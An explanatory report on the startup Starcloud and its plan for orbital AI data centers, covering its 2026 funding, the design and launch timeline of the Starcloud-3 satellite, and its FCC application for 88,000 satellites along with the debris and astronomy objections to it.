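# Starcloud-3 and Starcloud's plan for larger computing clusters in orbit

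## What Starcloud is and what it raised money to build

Starcloud is a company in Redmond, Washington, that wants to run AI data centers on satellites. An orbital data center is one or more satellites carrying data-center chips. Its operator sells either computing or the power and cooling for someone else's chips. Starcloud launched its first, a small one, in November 2025. It is now designing Starcloud-3, a 200-kilowatt satellite that it expects to be its first to match data centers on the ground for cost. It has also asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite constellations, for permission to operate up to 88,000 spacecraft. Investors have put $450 million into the company, nearly all of it in 2026.

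Orbit appeals to data center builders as a source of electricity. Data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's consumption, according to O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*, and AI is pushing demand up. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, argues that electricity supply on Earth cannot keep up. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, a podcast interview from early 2026, he said permitting a new 100-megawatt energy project takes five to ten years, particularly in North America. Starcloud's March 2026 announcement gave a shorter estimate, saying that permitting and building can take "up to five years".

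### From beamed power to data centers

Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded the company in 2024 as Lumen Orbit. Johnston had worked at the consultancy McKinsey, partly with government space agencies, and had co-founded an e-commerce venture. Feilden, the chief technology officer, had been an engineer at Oxford Space Systems and Airbus Defence and Space. Oltean, the chief engineer, came from the Redmond facility of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. The company changed its name in early 2025 because Lumen Technologies apparently had the right to "Lumen" for data centers, Johnston told GeekWire.

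Johnston traces the company to a weekend trip, about three years before the Sequoia interview, to the Texas site where SpaceX builds its large rocket, Starship. The size of the factories there persuaded him that launch prices would fall a long way, so he and Feilden began looking for a business that cheap launches would make possible. They started with space-based solar power, an old proposal to put very large solar panels in orbit and beam the energy down, before turning to data centers.

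That proposal would lose most of the energy in transmission. The founders also noticed that the remaining power would go to data centers, because developers were building most new energy projects on Earth to supply them. Putting the data center in orbit with the solar panels would avoid the transmission loss. Johnston said on The Daniel Mazur Podcast that the team already existed when it switched to this plan, and that it expected energy to be ten times cheaper than on Earth even after paying for launch. The company published a white paper in 2024 and went through the summer program of Y Combinator, a startup accelerator.

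Starcloud's early plan, described in the founders' Y Combinator launch post, *Starcloud Data Centers in Space*, was to train large AI models in orbit, with a bigger satellite every year up to gigawatt scale. GeekWire described solar arrays up to 2.5 miles (4 kilometers) across. Such a large structure is still a distant goal, but Starcloud now intends to mass-produce a much smaller satellite that works on its own.

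### How a data center works in orbit

Solar panels turn sunlight into electricity, which passes through a small battery that steadies the supply and then goes to the chips. The chips turn practically all of that electricity into heat as they calculate. A liquid carries the heat to radiators, which are panels that give it off as infrared light. The satellite sends the results by laser to other satellites, which relay them to the ground, or by radio directly to a ground station.

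Johnston's parts list for such a satellite consists of panels, radiators, the body, the chips with their memory and power supply, two lasers and a single reaction wheel. A reaction wheel is a heavy spinning disc that turns a spacecraft without using fuel, and most satellites carry at least three. Starcloud's design needs only one because it is long and thin. The Earth's gravity pulls slightly harder on the near end than on the far end, which holds the satellite upright and leaves only one axis to control.

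In May 2026, Starcloud ordered more than 50 Starlink laser terminals from SpaceX for more than 25 spacecraft, with links of up to 25 gigabits per second, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*.

Removing heat is the difficult part because space, though cold, is a vacuum, which insulates the satellite like the vacuum in a thermos flask. With no air or water to carry heat away, the satellite can shed it continuously only by emitting infrared light. The amount a radiator emits depends on its area and the fourth power of its temperature, so a hot radiator can be much smaller than a cool one. Johnston gives the example of a heat pump that takes coolant from the chips at 60 degrees Celsius and raises the radiator to 100. Measured from absolute zero, the temperature rises only 12 percent, from 333 to 373 kelvin, but each square meter emits about 57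 percent more heat. The pump also uses electricity, which itself becomes heat and offsets part of the gain.

The founders' launch post listed "passive cooling" among the advantages of space. By early 2026, Johnston estimated that dealing with heat took about 70 percent of Starcloud's engineering time. Most of the rest went into keeping chips reliable under radiation, because Starcloud does not plan to send people or robots to repair its first few generations of satellites.

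### An orbit that follows the sunrise

Starcloud plans to use a dawn–dusk sun-synchronous orbit, in which a satellite flies over the poles and follows the line where day meets night. This keeps it in sunlight nearly all the time, whereas most satellites in low orbit pass through the Earth's shadow about every hour and a half and need batteries to get through it. The plane of the orbit has to turn by about one degree a day to keep up as the Earth circles the Sun. At the right altitude and tilt, the gravity of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns it at this rate without using fuel.

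Satellites in this orbit are in sunlight almost all the time, though Johnston's claim that they are "never in Earth's eclipse" is slightly too strong. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that the solar arrays produce more than 95 percent of what they would in permanent full sunlight, which leaves room for short periods of shadow. Panels there still produce about eight times as much energy per square meter as panels on Earth, by Johnston's figure, because they are in near-constant sun above the weather and the atmosphere. The satellite also doesn't need the overnight storage that a solar-powered data center on the ground would need.

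### Answering requests rather than building models

Separate satellites are better suited to running AI models than to training the largest ones. Training, the process that produces a model, spreads one calculation over many chips that must constantly exchange data, so for the largest models the chips need to be close together. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Each request is independent of the others, so a satellite with a modest number of chips can handle its share alone.

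Starcloud has therefore chosen inference for Starcloud-3. Johnston estimated in early 2026 that training a leading model in orbit would take a single structure of perhaps 300 megawatts, to match the biggest site on the ground. That is the power of 1,500 Starcloud-3 satellites, and he expected the biggest site on Earth to be ten times larger by the time anyone could assemble such a structure. He also predicts that training will end up as less than one percent of all AI work. He has an interest in this forecast because his product suits the other 99 percent, but the engineering reason for starting with inference does not depend on it. He says the delay on a request would be under 50 milliseconds, as it is over Starlink, which is fast enough for a chatbot or a voice agent.

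Starcloud would like to supply what GeekWire calls a data-center "box", a satellite with power, cooling and communications, rather than sell a cloud service itself. A partner such as the cloud company Crusoe would install and run its own chips inside, and would pay for those chips, which are the most expensive part. Johnston concedes that Starcloud will probably have to act as a cloud provider at first, because nobody will trust it with their chips until it has shown a few times that the satellites work.

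### Why the plan waits for Starship

In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston says that computing in orbit is generally more expensive than on the ground today, largely because of launch costs. If those costs do not come down, he told Sequoia Capital, "we're, like, a terrible business". He expects SpaceX's Starship rocket to bring them down. SpaceX designed both of Starship's stages to fly again, whereas Falcon 9, which most satellite companies use now, throws away its upper stage on every flight. Starcloud has shaped Starcloud-3 to fit the slot through which Starship releases flat, stacked satellites.

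Outside analysts Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, also say that both the waiting time for launches and the pace of growth depend on Starship. Since then, in mid-November 2026, SpaceX has caught a Starship returning from orbit for the first time, as Jewett (2026) reported in *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*.

SpaceX is a competitor as well as a supplier. It is developing a satellite, the AI1, with computing capacity similar to Starcloud-3's, according to *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026). In late November the US government gave SpaceX permission for as many as a million data-center satellites, as Digital Journal (2026) reported in *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*. Johnston accepts that SpaceX will always have lower costs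 than Starcloud because it owns the rockets. He hopes that SpaceX will mainly serve its own AI work, and that some of the large cloud companies will prefer to buy capacity from someone other than Elon Musk.

### Four generations

| Satellite | Power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | about 1 kilowatt | In orbit since November 2025 |
| Starcloud-2 | about 8 kilowatts | Two satellites due to launch in 2027 |
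| Starcloud-3 | about 200 kilowatts | In design, with production lines under construction |
| Starcloud-4 | up to 5 gigawatts (long-term aim) | Concept |

The 5-gigawatt figure is the company's ambition for a single orbital data center, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Space data center startup Starcloud raises $170M at $1.1B valuation* (2026), not the rating of a finished design. The company announced in March that Starcloud-2 would generate 100 times the power of Starcloud-1, but the increase from about 1 kilowatt to about 8 is eightfold. While the company waits for Starship, Starcloud-2 is meant to earn money from inference for customers such as US government agencies, partly by analyzing other satellites' data in orbit.

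### The two funding rounds of 2026

Starcloud first raised $2.4 million in pre-seed funding, then $21 million in a two-part seed round. On March 30, 2026, Starcloud (2026) announced a $170 million Series A, usually a startup's first large venture-capital round, at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Benchmark, a venture-capital firm, led the first of two tranches with EQT taking part, and the two firms led the second together. EQT is a private equity group that owns more than 70 data centers, so it knows the competing product well. Starcloud said it would spend the money on designing and building Starcloud-3, a factory, hiring and launch contracts. It also promised to launch Starcloud-2 "later this year".

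On August 21 the company extended the round by $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion. Manhattan West, an investment firm that had also taken part in March, led the extension. The chipmaker Nvidia and the investment arm of Cisco, which makes networking equipment, joined as new investors. The company's announcement, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026), lists three uses for the money: more manufacturing capacity, engineering work with Nvidia, and "procurement of future launch allocation". Starcloud will do the manufacturing in a 100,000-square-foot building in Woodinville, Washington. Its work with Nvidia is on the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a version of Nvidia's current computing platform that can withstand radiation and the other conditions of orbit. The Next Web noted that Starcloud, which then had 25 employees,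 had not said whether it held any launch contract beyond the 2027 flights.

The $2.3 billion valuation includes the new cash. Without it, investors valued the existing business at about $2.05 billion, nearly double the March figure, although Starcloud had launched nothing in the five months between and Starcloud-2 had slipped into 2027. SpaceX's stock-market listing explains part of the increase. *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (Jayaprakash, 2026) reported that the listing had revived investors' interest in space, particularly in orbital data centers. Johnston says Nvidia invested because of Starcloud-1's flight data and examined the engineering more closely than any venture investor had. Nvidia contributed $25 million, a tenth of the round, according to one unnamed person. Nvidia also benefits from any new place to put chips, so its investment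 is weaker evidence about Starcloud's costs than a large customer order would be.

The August extension was still Starcloud's latest announced funding in early December 2026. On September 30, Boyle (2026), in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*, reported that Firefly Aerospace's Elytra spacecraft will carry a prototype Starcloud data center around the Moon in 2028. Starcloud had presented its satellites in August as an early flight platform for Nvidia's space hardware, but December 1 brought news that Nvidia had unveiled a redesign of Vera Rubin for space that it developed with SpaceX, according to Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*.

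## What the company has said about Starcloud-3

Nearly every public number for Starcloud-3 comes from Philip Johnston, who has described the satellite in podcasts, at an industry event and to reporters. The company's press releases repeat a few of them. These statements are good evidence of what Starcloud intends to build and when its plans changed, but weak evidence that the design will work. Johnston needs to raise money for the company, and interviews do not include drawings, a mass breakdown or test results that an outside engineer could check.

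The same 200 kilowatts and three tons appear in the interviews with Sequoia Capital and McKinsey and in SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, from spring 2026, but Johnston supplied the figures each time, so the repetition adds little support for them. Spoken numbers also tend to be rough. Johnston told McKinsey that Starcloud-2 was a ten-kilowatt satellite but told Sequoia Capital it was an eight-kilowatt one.

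### The satellite part by part

Starcloud-3 would weigh about three metric tons. For comparison with its 200 kilowatts, Johnston says the International Space Station's radiators give off around 70 kilowatts of heat.

Starcloud is shaping Starcloud-3 to fit the slot through which Starship releases satellites, which Johnston calls the "Pez dispenser". SpaceX is preparing to launch the next version of its internet satellites, Starlink V3, through this slot, and Starcloud is designing to the same format. That limits the folded satellite's volume and mass.

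Johnston expects one Starship to carry 50 Starcloud-3 satellites, or about 10 megawatts per launch. That number of satellites looks more like an assumption about the Starlink format than the result of a packing study. He introduced it with "let's say" in a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026), and he kept it after the satellite became heavier.

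After leaving the rocket, the satellite unfolds solar panels that would cover several tennis courts. Johnston suggested to MCJ that the ordinary silicon cells used in solar farms are now good enough for space. They turn about 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, compared with 30 percent for the gallium arsenide cells that spacecraft builders used to prefer, but gallium arsenide costs about a hundred times more per watt. His figures for the panels are consistent. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, so cells with 20 percent efficiency need roughly 735 square meters, a little under three doubles courts, to produce 200 kilowatts. Panels lose a few percent of their output every year in orbit, and Starcloud plans to fit more of them than the satellite needs at first.

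The central body holds the small battery and the chips with their memory and power electronics. Coolant runs past heatsinks next to the chips and out to a large folding radiator. Starcloud-2 will carry a smaller version, and Johnston describes the step from that satellite to Starcloud-3 as "just scaling it up". He has not publicly settled on a temperature for the radiator. He told MCJ it would run at about 50 degrees Celsius, but the heat pump he described to Sequoia Capital would raise it to 100. At the higher temperature, the radiator could be a little over half the size.

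Johnston told GeekWire in December 2025 that the satellites would orbit the Earth in a "train", each passing data to the next by laser. Because each satellite would always aim at the same neighbor, Starcloud would fix the laser in place and correct the beam with a finely adjustable mirror. Starcloud-3 would also omit phased-array antennas, the flat panels that steer radio beams electronically and account for much of a Starlink satellite's mass and cost. Using a single reaction wheel would save more mass.

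Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the satellites are too small to justify sending repair robots from one to the next, though he could imagine robots maintaining a larger structure. Starcloud would instead duplicate the critical systems and use software to work around failed components. If a whole satellite failed, the others would take over its work.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the satellite would work for "five, six years" and told McKinsey about five, to match the useful life of the chips. The current plan is for satellites to then leave orbit and burn up in the atmosphere. Johnston has also raised the possibility of running them for longer, since their electricity costs nothing once they are in orbit, and of parking old ones in a higher "graveyard" orbit.

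### How 100 kilowatts became 200

Until the end of 2025, Johnston described a satellite half as powerful. TBPN Digest's *Star Cloud founder defends space-based GPU compute* (2025), a summary of an October 27 interview, reports that Starcloud was planning 100-kilowatt satellites. In December he described Starcloud-3 to GeekWire as a spacecraft of about two tons and 100 kilowatts. He gave the same power figure in the MCJ interview, recorded on December 11. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its newest on the market, were approaching one kilowatt each, which would allow about 100 per satellite.

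The host then asked whether the panels might become even larger. Johnston answered that the dispenser limits each satellite's volume and mass, and that "you can't really go above" a power that the published transcript gives as "1150 kilowatts". This is almost certainly a mishearing of "100 to 150", because moments later Johnston calculated five megawatts per launch from 50 satellites, or 100 kilowatts each.

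The figures had changed by March 30, 2026, when Starcloud announced its Series A. The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* described Starcloud-3 as a 200-kilowatt, three-ton spacecraft for the same dispenser.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per satellite | 100 kilowatts | 200 kilowatts |
| Mass per satellite | 2 tons | 3 tons |
| Specific power (watts per kilogram) | 50 | 67 |
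| Power of 50 satellites | 5 megawatts | 10 megawatts |
| Mass of 50 satellites | 100 tons | 150 tons |

The last three rows follow from the first two. Starcloud now has to get a third more power from each kilogram of satellite. If it succeeds, it will launch 15 kilograms per kilowatt instead of 20, which cuts the launch cost for a given amount of computing by a quarter. But a full load of 50 satellites would weigh 50% more than before, so Starship would have to lift 150 tons or carry fewer satellites.

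Johnston gave no reason for the change when he described the larger satellite to Sequoia Capital, McKinsey and SpaceNews. Starcloud's engineers may have found a lighter radiator or a tighter way to fold the panels. Johnston told SpaceNews that they had designed and mocked up a radiator with about a tenth of the mass per watt of the space station's and were testing it. SpaceX may have led its customers to expect more room or a heavier load, and in December Johnston already thought that the five megawatts per launch could "probably scale up". The two figures may also measure different things, such as the power that reaches the chips and the output of new panels.

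The December limit deserves some weight because Johnston stated it while his host was inviting him to promise more. It also came from SpaceX's dispenser, which Starcloud cannot enlarge. Until Starcloud explains how it got past that limit, the 200-kilowatt figure is best read as a design target.

### The Space-1 Vera Rubin Module

The chips that Starcloud hopes to fly are not yet in production. Nvidia announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module at its developer conference in March 2026. The module is based on the Rubin platform, which Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) describes as a family of six chips. The Rubin GPU does the AI calculations, the Vera CPU is a general-purpose processor, and the other four handle networking and data movement.

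NVIDIA (2026) said that, for inference in space, the module's GPU provides up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100, the chip aboard Starcloud-1. The company did not give the module's mass or electricity use, so the "25 times" figure is not enough to calculate how much computing 200 kilowatts could power. It also gave no release date, saying that the module would be available "at a later date" and adding its usual warning that it offers such products on a "when-and-if-available basis".

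Nvidia named Starcloud among six space companies using its hardware. Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud was working with Nvidia's "ruggedization team" on a chip optimized for mass, heat and radiation. In August, GeekWire reported that Starcloud planned to equip future satellites with it. Starcloud hopes to fly the module in late 2028, according to Payload's *Starcloud announces $250M Series A extension*, but Nvidia still has to build it.

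Johnston said in August that his engineers were working on three questions about the module, which The Next Web and Payload both reported:

- **How hot should the chip run?** A hotter chip allows a smaller radiator, but running chips hot shortens their lives, and nobody will be there to replace them.
- **Where should the radiation shielding go?** Shielding adds mass, so its position affects how much of the three tons remains for panels and radiators.
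- **How can the hardware survive the launch?** A rocket shakes its cargo far more violently than anything a server meets in a building, and every added brace or mount weighs something.

All three questions affect the satellite's mass. Starcloud gave that mass as three tons in March, five months before Johnston described the questions as open, so the figure must rest on assumptions about the answers. The company was already building production lines for Starcloud-3 in August, which gives it a reason to settle the design early.

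The module may not fly on every Starcloud-3, or on the first. Johnston's late-2028 date is for the chip, and Starcloud could fly it on a smaller satellite before Starcloud-3 is ready. Partners such as Crusoe would also choose their own chips, so Starcloud would have to design cooling and shielding to suit them.

SpaceX may get Nvidia's newest chips into orbit first. On August 24, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first satellite in Starmind, SpaceX's own data center constellation, would use an adapted Vera Rubin NVL72, the full cabinet of chips that Nvidia sells to data centers. On December 1, Nvidia introduced the adapted version as Kyber Galaxy and said it would lead to a reference architecture, a standard design that other space companies can build on. Kyber Galaxy connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in about a third of the usual space and weighs about half a ton, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's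 Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72*. Nvidia plans to launch it in 2027 and has named no customer besides SpaceX.

Starcloud could in principle adopt the same design. That would spare it some of the engineering that Johnston described in August, but would also weaken his claim that Starcloud has a long head start in running data-center chips in orbit. If both schedules hold, SpaceX will be operating Vera Rubin hardware in space about a year before Starcloud flies its first module.

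### The launch dates Johnston has given

Starcloud-3 needs Starship, so most of Johnston's dates are really guesses about when SpaceX will start carrying other companies' satellites on it.

| When he said it | Where | Date given | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2025 | TBPN Digest | 2027 | Commercial viability of 100-kilowatt satellites |
| December 11, 2025 | MCJ | In about three years, so late 2028 | Competing with data centers on the ground on energy cost |
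| Early 2026 | Sequoia Capital | Mid to late 2028 | First commercial payloads on Starship |
| 2026, exact date not given | McKinsey | 2028, with a possible slip to 2029 or 2030 | Starcloud-3 |
| March 2026 | The Next Web | 2028 or 2029 | Starship opening to commercial customers |
| Spring 2026 | SpaceNews | "Probably 2029 or 2030" | First commercial payloads on Starship |
| August 2026 | Payload | Late 2028 | First flight of the Space-1 module |

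The 2027 date is the least reliable. It comes from a summary, not a transcript, and does not fit that summary's prediction that launch costs will fall far enough only "within 3–5 years", between 2028 and 2030. If the 2027 date is excluded, Johnston's expected date slipped by about a year, from the second half of 2028 to 2029 or 2030.

Two of the interviews show how he arrived at his dates. He told Sequoia Capital that Starship would carry its first Starlink V3 satellites at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that other companies' payloads would follow 12 to 18 months later. A few months afterward he gave SpaceNews the same dates for the first Starlink satellites but said other payloads would follow 18 to 24 months later. That would put the first commercial payloads between mid-2028 and early 2029, yet he concluded "probably 2029 or 2030". He may have been allowing for further delay without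 saying so. The first commercial payload may also not be Starcloud's, because other companies will want those flights too.

The McKinsey date is the only one given for Starcloud-3 by name, and it is a three-year range. Johnston's remarks in August suggest the middle of that range. Falcon 9 is due to retire in 2028, and he said it would be "challenging for us" if Starcloud could not book any SpaceX launches in 2029. If Starship is late, he plans to keep launching small satellites like Starcloud-2.

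### What Starcloud has not disclosed

Johnston has not said how many chips a Starcloud-3 would carry. In December 2025 he used a figure of one kilowatt per chip, and at that rate 200 kilowatts could run at most 200 chips. The real number would be lower because networking, storage and coolant pumps also need electricity, and lower still if each chip draws more than a kilowatt. SpaceX chose a 72-GPU system for its own satellite, so a count well below 100 is plausible.

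He also has not said whether the 200 kilowatts is the output of the solar panels or the power that reaches the chips, or whether it describes a new satellite or one near the end of its life. Panels that lose three percent of their output a year are down by about 14 percent after five years, so a satellite would have to start with about 233 kilowatts to still deliver 200 at that age. Johnston's total of 20 gigawatts for 88,000 satellites works out to 227 kilowatts each, though he was probably just rounding up.

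Starcloud has not published a breakdown of the three tons by panels, radiators, shielding, structure and chips. If the computing hardware weighed half a ton, Nvidia's figure for Kyber Galaxy, about 2.5 tons would remain for everything else. That estimate is uncertain because TechSpot could not establish whether Nvidia's figure includes the radiators and solar arrays.

Starcloud has not given a price for the satellite. Johnston's closest figure is less than $5 million per megawatt for the infrastructure, meaning everything except the chips. For a Starcloud-3, that would be under $1 million. The figure apparently excludes the launch, since sending three tons to orbit would cost $1.5 million even at the $500 per kilogram he hopes for. The chips, which Starcloud wants its customers to buy, would add much more.

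## The filing for 88,000 satellites and the plans beyond it

On February 4, 2026, Starcloud asked the FCC for permission to launch and operate up to 88,000 satellites. The application, signed by chief technology officer Ezra Feilden, is the company's most formal account of the constellation (Starcloud, 2026). In *Comments on Starcloud's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works to keep space usable, put the number of active satellites in low orbit that April at around 15,000. Starcloud's full constellation would have almost six times as many.

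Starcloud's FCC application deserves more weight than statements on a podcast, because a company can lose its license for misleading the agency. But most of the application is promises about satellites that Starcloud has not finished designing.

### What Starcloud asked for

The satellites would fly 600 to 850 kilometers up, in dawn–dusk orbits that cross the equator at about six o'clock local time. Starcloud would arrange them in shells, or bands of altitude, up to 50 kilometers deep. All the satellites would have the same size, mass and control systems but could carry different chips, which suits the plan to let partners install their own.

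Almost all data would travel by laser to another company's satellites, which would relay it to the ground. Starcloud names Starlink, Amazon's Leo network, Terrawave and Kepler as possible partners. With this arrangement, Starcloud would not need its own network of ground stations, but its satellites could not serve customers without a partner's network. Its satellites might also carry a backup radio for tracking and commands, using frequencies of 18.8–19.3 gigahertz down and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz up. Starcloud would have to avoid interfering with other users of those frequencies and could not ask for protection from their interference.

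Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, an attachment to its FCC application, describes a design in which the battery runs only the satellite's low-power systems. The chips take their electricity straight from the solar panels, so they would stop working whenever the satellite passed into the Earth's shadow, which Starcloud expects to be rare. Johnston does not mention this power arrangement in his interviews.

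The same report gives the satellite's ratio of area to mass as 0.221 square meters per kilogram. For a three-ton satellite, this means an average cross-section of about 660 square meters, which is consistent with the 735 square meters of panels that 200 kilowatts would need. The ratio doesn't confirm the mass or the panel area, because a smaller and lighter satellite could have the same ratio.

Starcloud does not say how many shells there would be or how many satellites each would hold. Its FCC technical form, *Satellite Space Station Authorizations*, describes only two representative satellites, at altitudes of 600 and 850 kilometers. The form lists a tolerance of 100 kilometers either way on those altitudes, which is hard to reconcile with shells 50 kilometers deep. It also allows the orbital planes to be up to 30 degrees, or two hours of local time, either side of the nominal one, so some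 satellites could cross the equator as early as four o'clock or as late as eight.

### What happens to a dead satellite

Starcloud gave the FCC two different accounts of how a satellite would re-enter the atmosphere at the end of its five-year life. In the main application, the company promises "controlled atmospheric re-entry", meaning it would choose where the satellite comes down. In the debris report, it plans on uncontrolled re-entry and says it will attempt a controlled one "but not rely on" it. The debris report is more specific and probably the better guide.

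Starcloud calculates that if a satellite lost the ability to maneuver at 850 kilometers, drag from the thin upper atmosphere would take 16.2 years to bring it down. The FCC wants satellites out of low orbit within five years of the end of their mission, and Starcloud says it would meet that rule because working satellites would leave orbit under their own power. For failed satellites, it cites an older NASA limit of 25 years. New satellites would start at a lower altitude, so that any that failed early would fall quickly.

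Other answers are incomplete. The FCC asks whether a satellite will contain liquids that would persist as droplets if they leaked, and if so, how long the droplets would stay in orbit and how well the satellite contains and shields the liquid. Starcloud says only that its satellites will contain such liquids. The propellant is water-based and should evaporate, so the liquid is probably the coolant, which would be pumped through a radiator exposed to tiny meteoroids and debris.

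Starcloud also states in the report's overview that, based on NASA's standard software, the risks of collision and falling debris are within limits. The report does not include the results, and Starcloud says later in it that it "will assess" the collision risk and "will conduct" the full re-entry assessment.

### The rules Starcloud wants the FCC to waive

In its *Waiver Requests*, Starcloud asks to skip the processing round, in which the FCC considers applicants for the same frequencies together so that the first does not shut out the rest. It also asks to be exempt from the rules that normally require an operator to launch half of its constellation within six years and all of it within nine, and to back those deadlines with a bond that rises to $5 million. Finally, it asks to be excused from filling in the technical form for every orbit.

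Starcloud argues that these rules exist to stop companies from hoarding radio spectrum, whereas it would use very little and claim no priority over anyone. SpaceX had made nearly the same argument in its own application a few days earlier. The argument is a good one about spectrum, but it leaves out physical room in orbit, which is the scarcer resource for a constellation that communicates by laser.

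*Assembly Line Breaks Down* (2026), a paper from the technology-policy think tank TechFreedom, calls deployment deadlines "a critical first line of defense" against speculative and oversized applications. The deadlines matter more here than the $5 million bond, because the bond comes to only about $57 for each of the 88,000 satellites, too little to discipline a company that has raised $450 million.

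Starcloud tells the FCC that its plans are not speculative and cites $13.1 billion in letters of interest from large cloud companies, though such letters do not normally commit anyone to buy.

### Accepted for filing, but not licensed

The FCC has accepted Starcloud's application for filing, which only opens the review. Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) reported this as the FCC having "accepted the scheme" on March 13, 2026. In its standard wording for these notices, the FCC says that it accepts an application after an initial look at the paperwork and may still return it. The public can then comment and the applicant can reply before the FCC grants the license, grants it with conditions or refuses it. The FCC does not appear to have decided on Starcloud's application by early December 2026.

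The FCC accepted SpaceX's application for filing on February 4, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), and approved it on November 25, as *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reported. At the same pace, Starcloud would have its answer around the start of 2027.

SpaceX also got much of the relief that Starcloud wants. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that the FCC required no bond and no environmental review. Canales once worked for Viasat, a satellite operator that opposed SpaceX's application. SpaceX has until November 2033 to put its first satellite in orbit and until November 2040 to complete the constellation, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). These deadlines are far looser than the usual six and nine years. The FCC has also drafted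 licensing rules that would drop the bond for at least some satellites in lower orbits, which might make Starcloud's request unnecessary.

The FCC looks likely to approve Starcloud's filing in some form. Because Starcloud has only one satellite in orbit, the FCC may treat it more cautiously than a company with thousands, and it could license a smaller number first. Permission is easy to get compared with everything else the plan needs. A license for all 88,000 satellites would show that the FCC had no decisive objection to them, but Starcloud would still have to prove it could build them.

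### The objections

The Secure World Foundation filed comments on April 10, asking the FCC to deny or defer the waivers and to authorize the constellation in phases, with each expansion depending on how well the satellites already in orbit had performed. The American Astronomical Society (2026), which represents professional astronomers in the United States, filed on April 13 and asked the FCC to reject the application as it stood. Starcloud does not seem to have replied publicly to either, so the application it had already filed is the closest thing to a response.

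The foundation's main concern is that the FCC's safety limits apply to one satellite at a time. A risk that is acceptable for one may not be acceptable for tens of thousands. The limits in Starcloud's debris report show how quickly the numbers grow:

| Limit for each satellite | Result if all 88,000 only just met it |
|---|---|
| 99 percent chance of successful disposal | 880 dead satellites in every five-year generation |
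| 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a large object | 88 collisions in every generation |
| 1-in-10,000 chance of a casualty from re-entry | Nearly two casualties a year |

These are upper limits, and Starcloud says it will do much better. It aims to dispose of more than 99.9 percent of its satellites successfully, which would leave fewer than 88 dead satellites per generation. It would also maneuver to avoid other objects at a tenth of the usual collision risk threshold, and it intends the satellites to burn up completely. But Starcloud has operated only one small satellite, so it has no record to support a failure rate below one in a thousand. A satellite that died at 850 kilometers, the top of the range, would stay in orbit for 16 years, so failures from three generations would accumulate. With 99 percent reliability and every failure at that altitude, about 2,900 dead satellites would eventually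 be in orbit at once.

The foundation also objected to Starcloud's description of its altitudes as "lightly used", pointing out that the term has no agreed benchmark. The claim has since become weaker. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that SpaceX's license covers 500 to 1,002 kilometers, which includes all of Starcloud's range. A third company, Cowboy Space, has applied for 20,000 data-center satellites in dawn–dusk orbits between 700 and 1,000 kilometers.

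Viasat and Amazon objected to SpaceX's application, citing collision risks and radio interference. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition* (2026) that it sought no exclusive use of any spectrum or orbit. Starcloud could say the same, but satellites from two constellations can collide or interfere with each other's signals even if neither operator claims exclusive rights. Starcloud promises to share its satellites' positions and planned maneuvers, and to move its own satellite if it cannot reach agreement with the other operator.

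The astronomers object to the orbit itself because satellites that are always in sunlight are always bright. The society argues that many observatories would see them all night, but the geometry only partly supports this. A satellite 850 kilometers up is above the horizon only for places within about 28 degrees of the point beneath it, measured around the Earth, and a dawn–dusk satellite stays near the line between day and night. At the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, 30 degrees south of the equator, the satellites would be in view after dusk and before dawn but below the horizon for several hours around midnight. Astronomers there would still lose good observing time at both ends of every night. Observatories much closer to the poles could see the satellites all night.

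Starcloud offers "established brightness mitigation measures" without saying which. It could reduce reflected sunlight by tilting or coating its panels, but it can't do the same for the infrared light that also worries the society, because the satellites stay cool by giving off infrared. The society also fears that stray emissions from the electronics of 88,000 satellites would cause problems for radio astronomy.

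If each satellite lasts five years, 17,600 would have to re-enter every year. At three tons each, they would bring down about 53,000 tons of material a year, much of which would turn into fine metal particles in the upper atmosphere. The society cites research suggesting that these particles could affect clouds and the Earth's heat balance, and notes that Starcloud supplied no environmental assessment. Scientists don't yet know how large the effect would be. The FCC did not require a review from SpaceX, so it probably won't require one from Starcloud.

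The society also defends the bond as proof that an operator can afford to dispose of its satellites. This is the society's weakest argument, because the bond secures the deployment deadlines rather than satellite disposal.

### 17.6 gigawatts or 20?

Johnston has put the power of the full constellation at 20 gigawatts, but 88,000 satellites at 200 kilowatts each would provide 17.6 gigawatts. Reaching 20 would take another 12,000 satellites. He may have rounded up, or he may have counted the output of new panels, which would total 20.5 gigawatts if they had enough spare capacity to offset five years of wear. The safer upper limit on computing power is 17.6 gigawatts.

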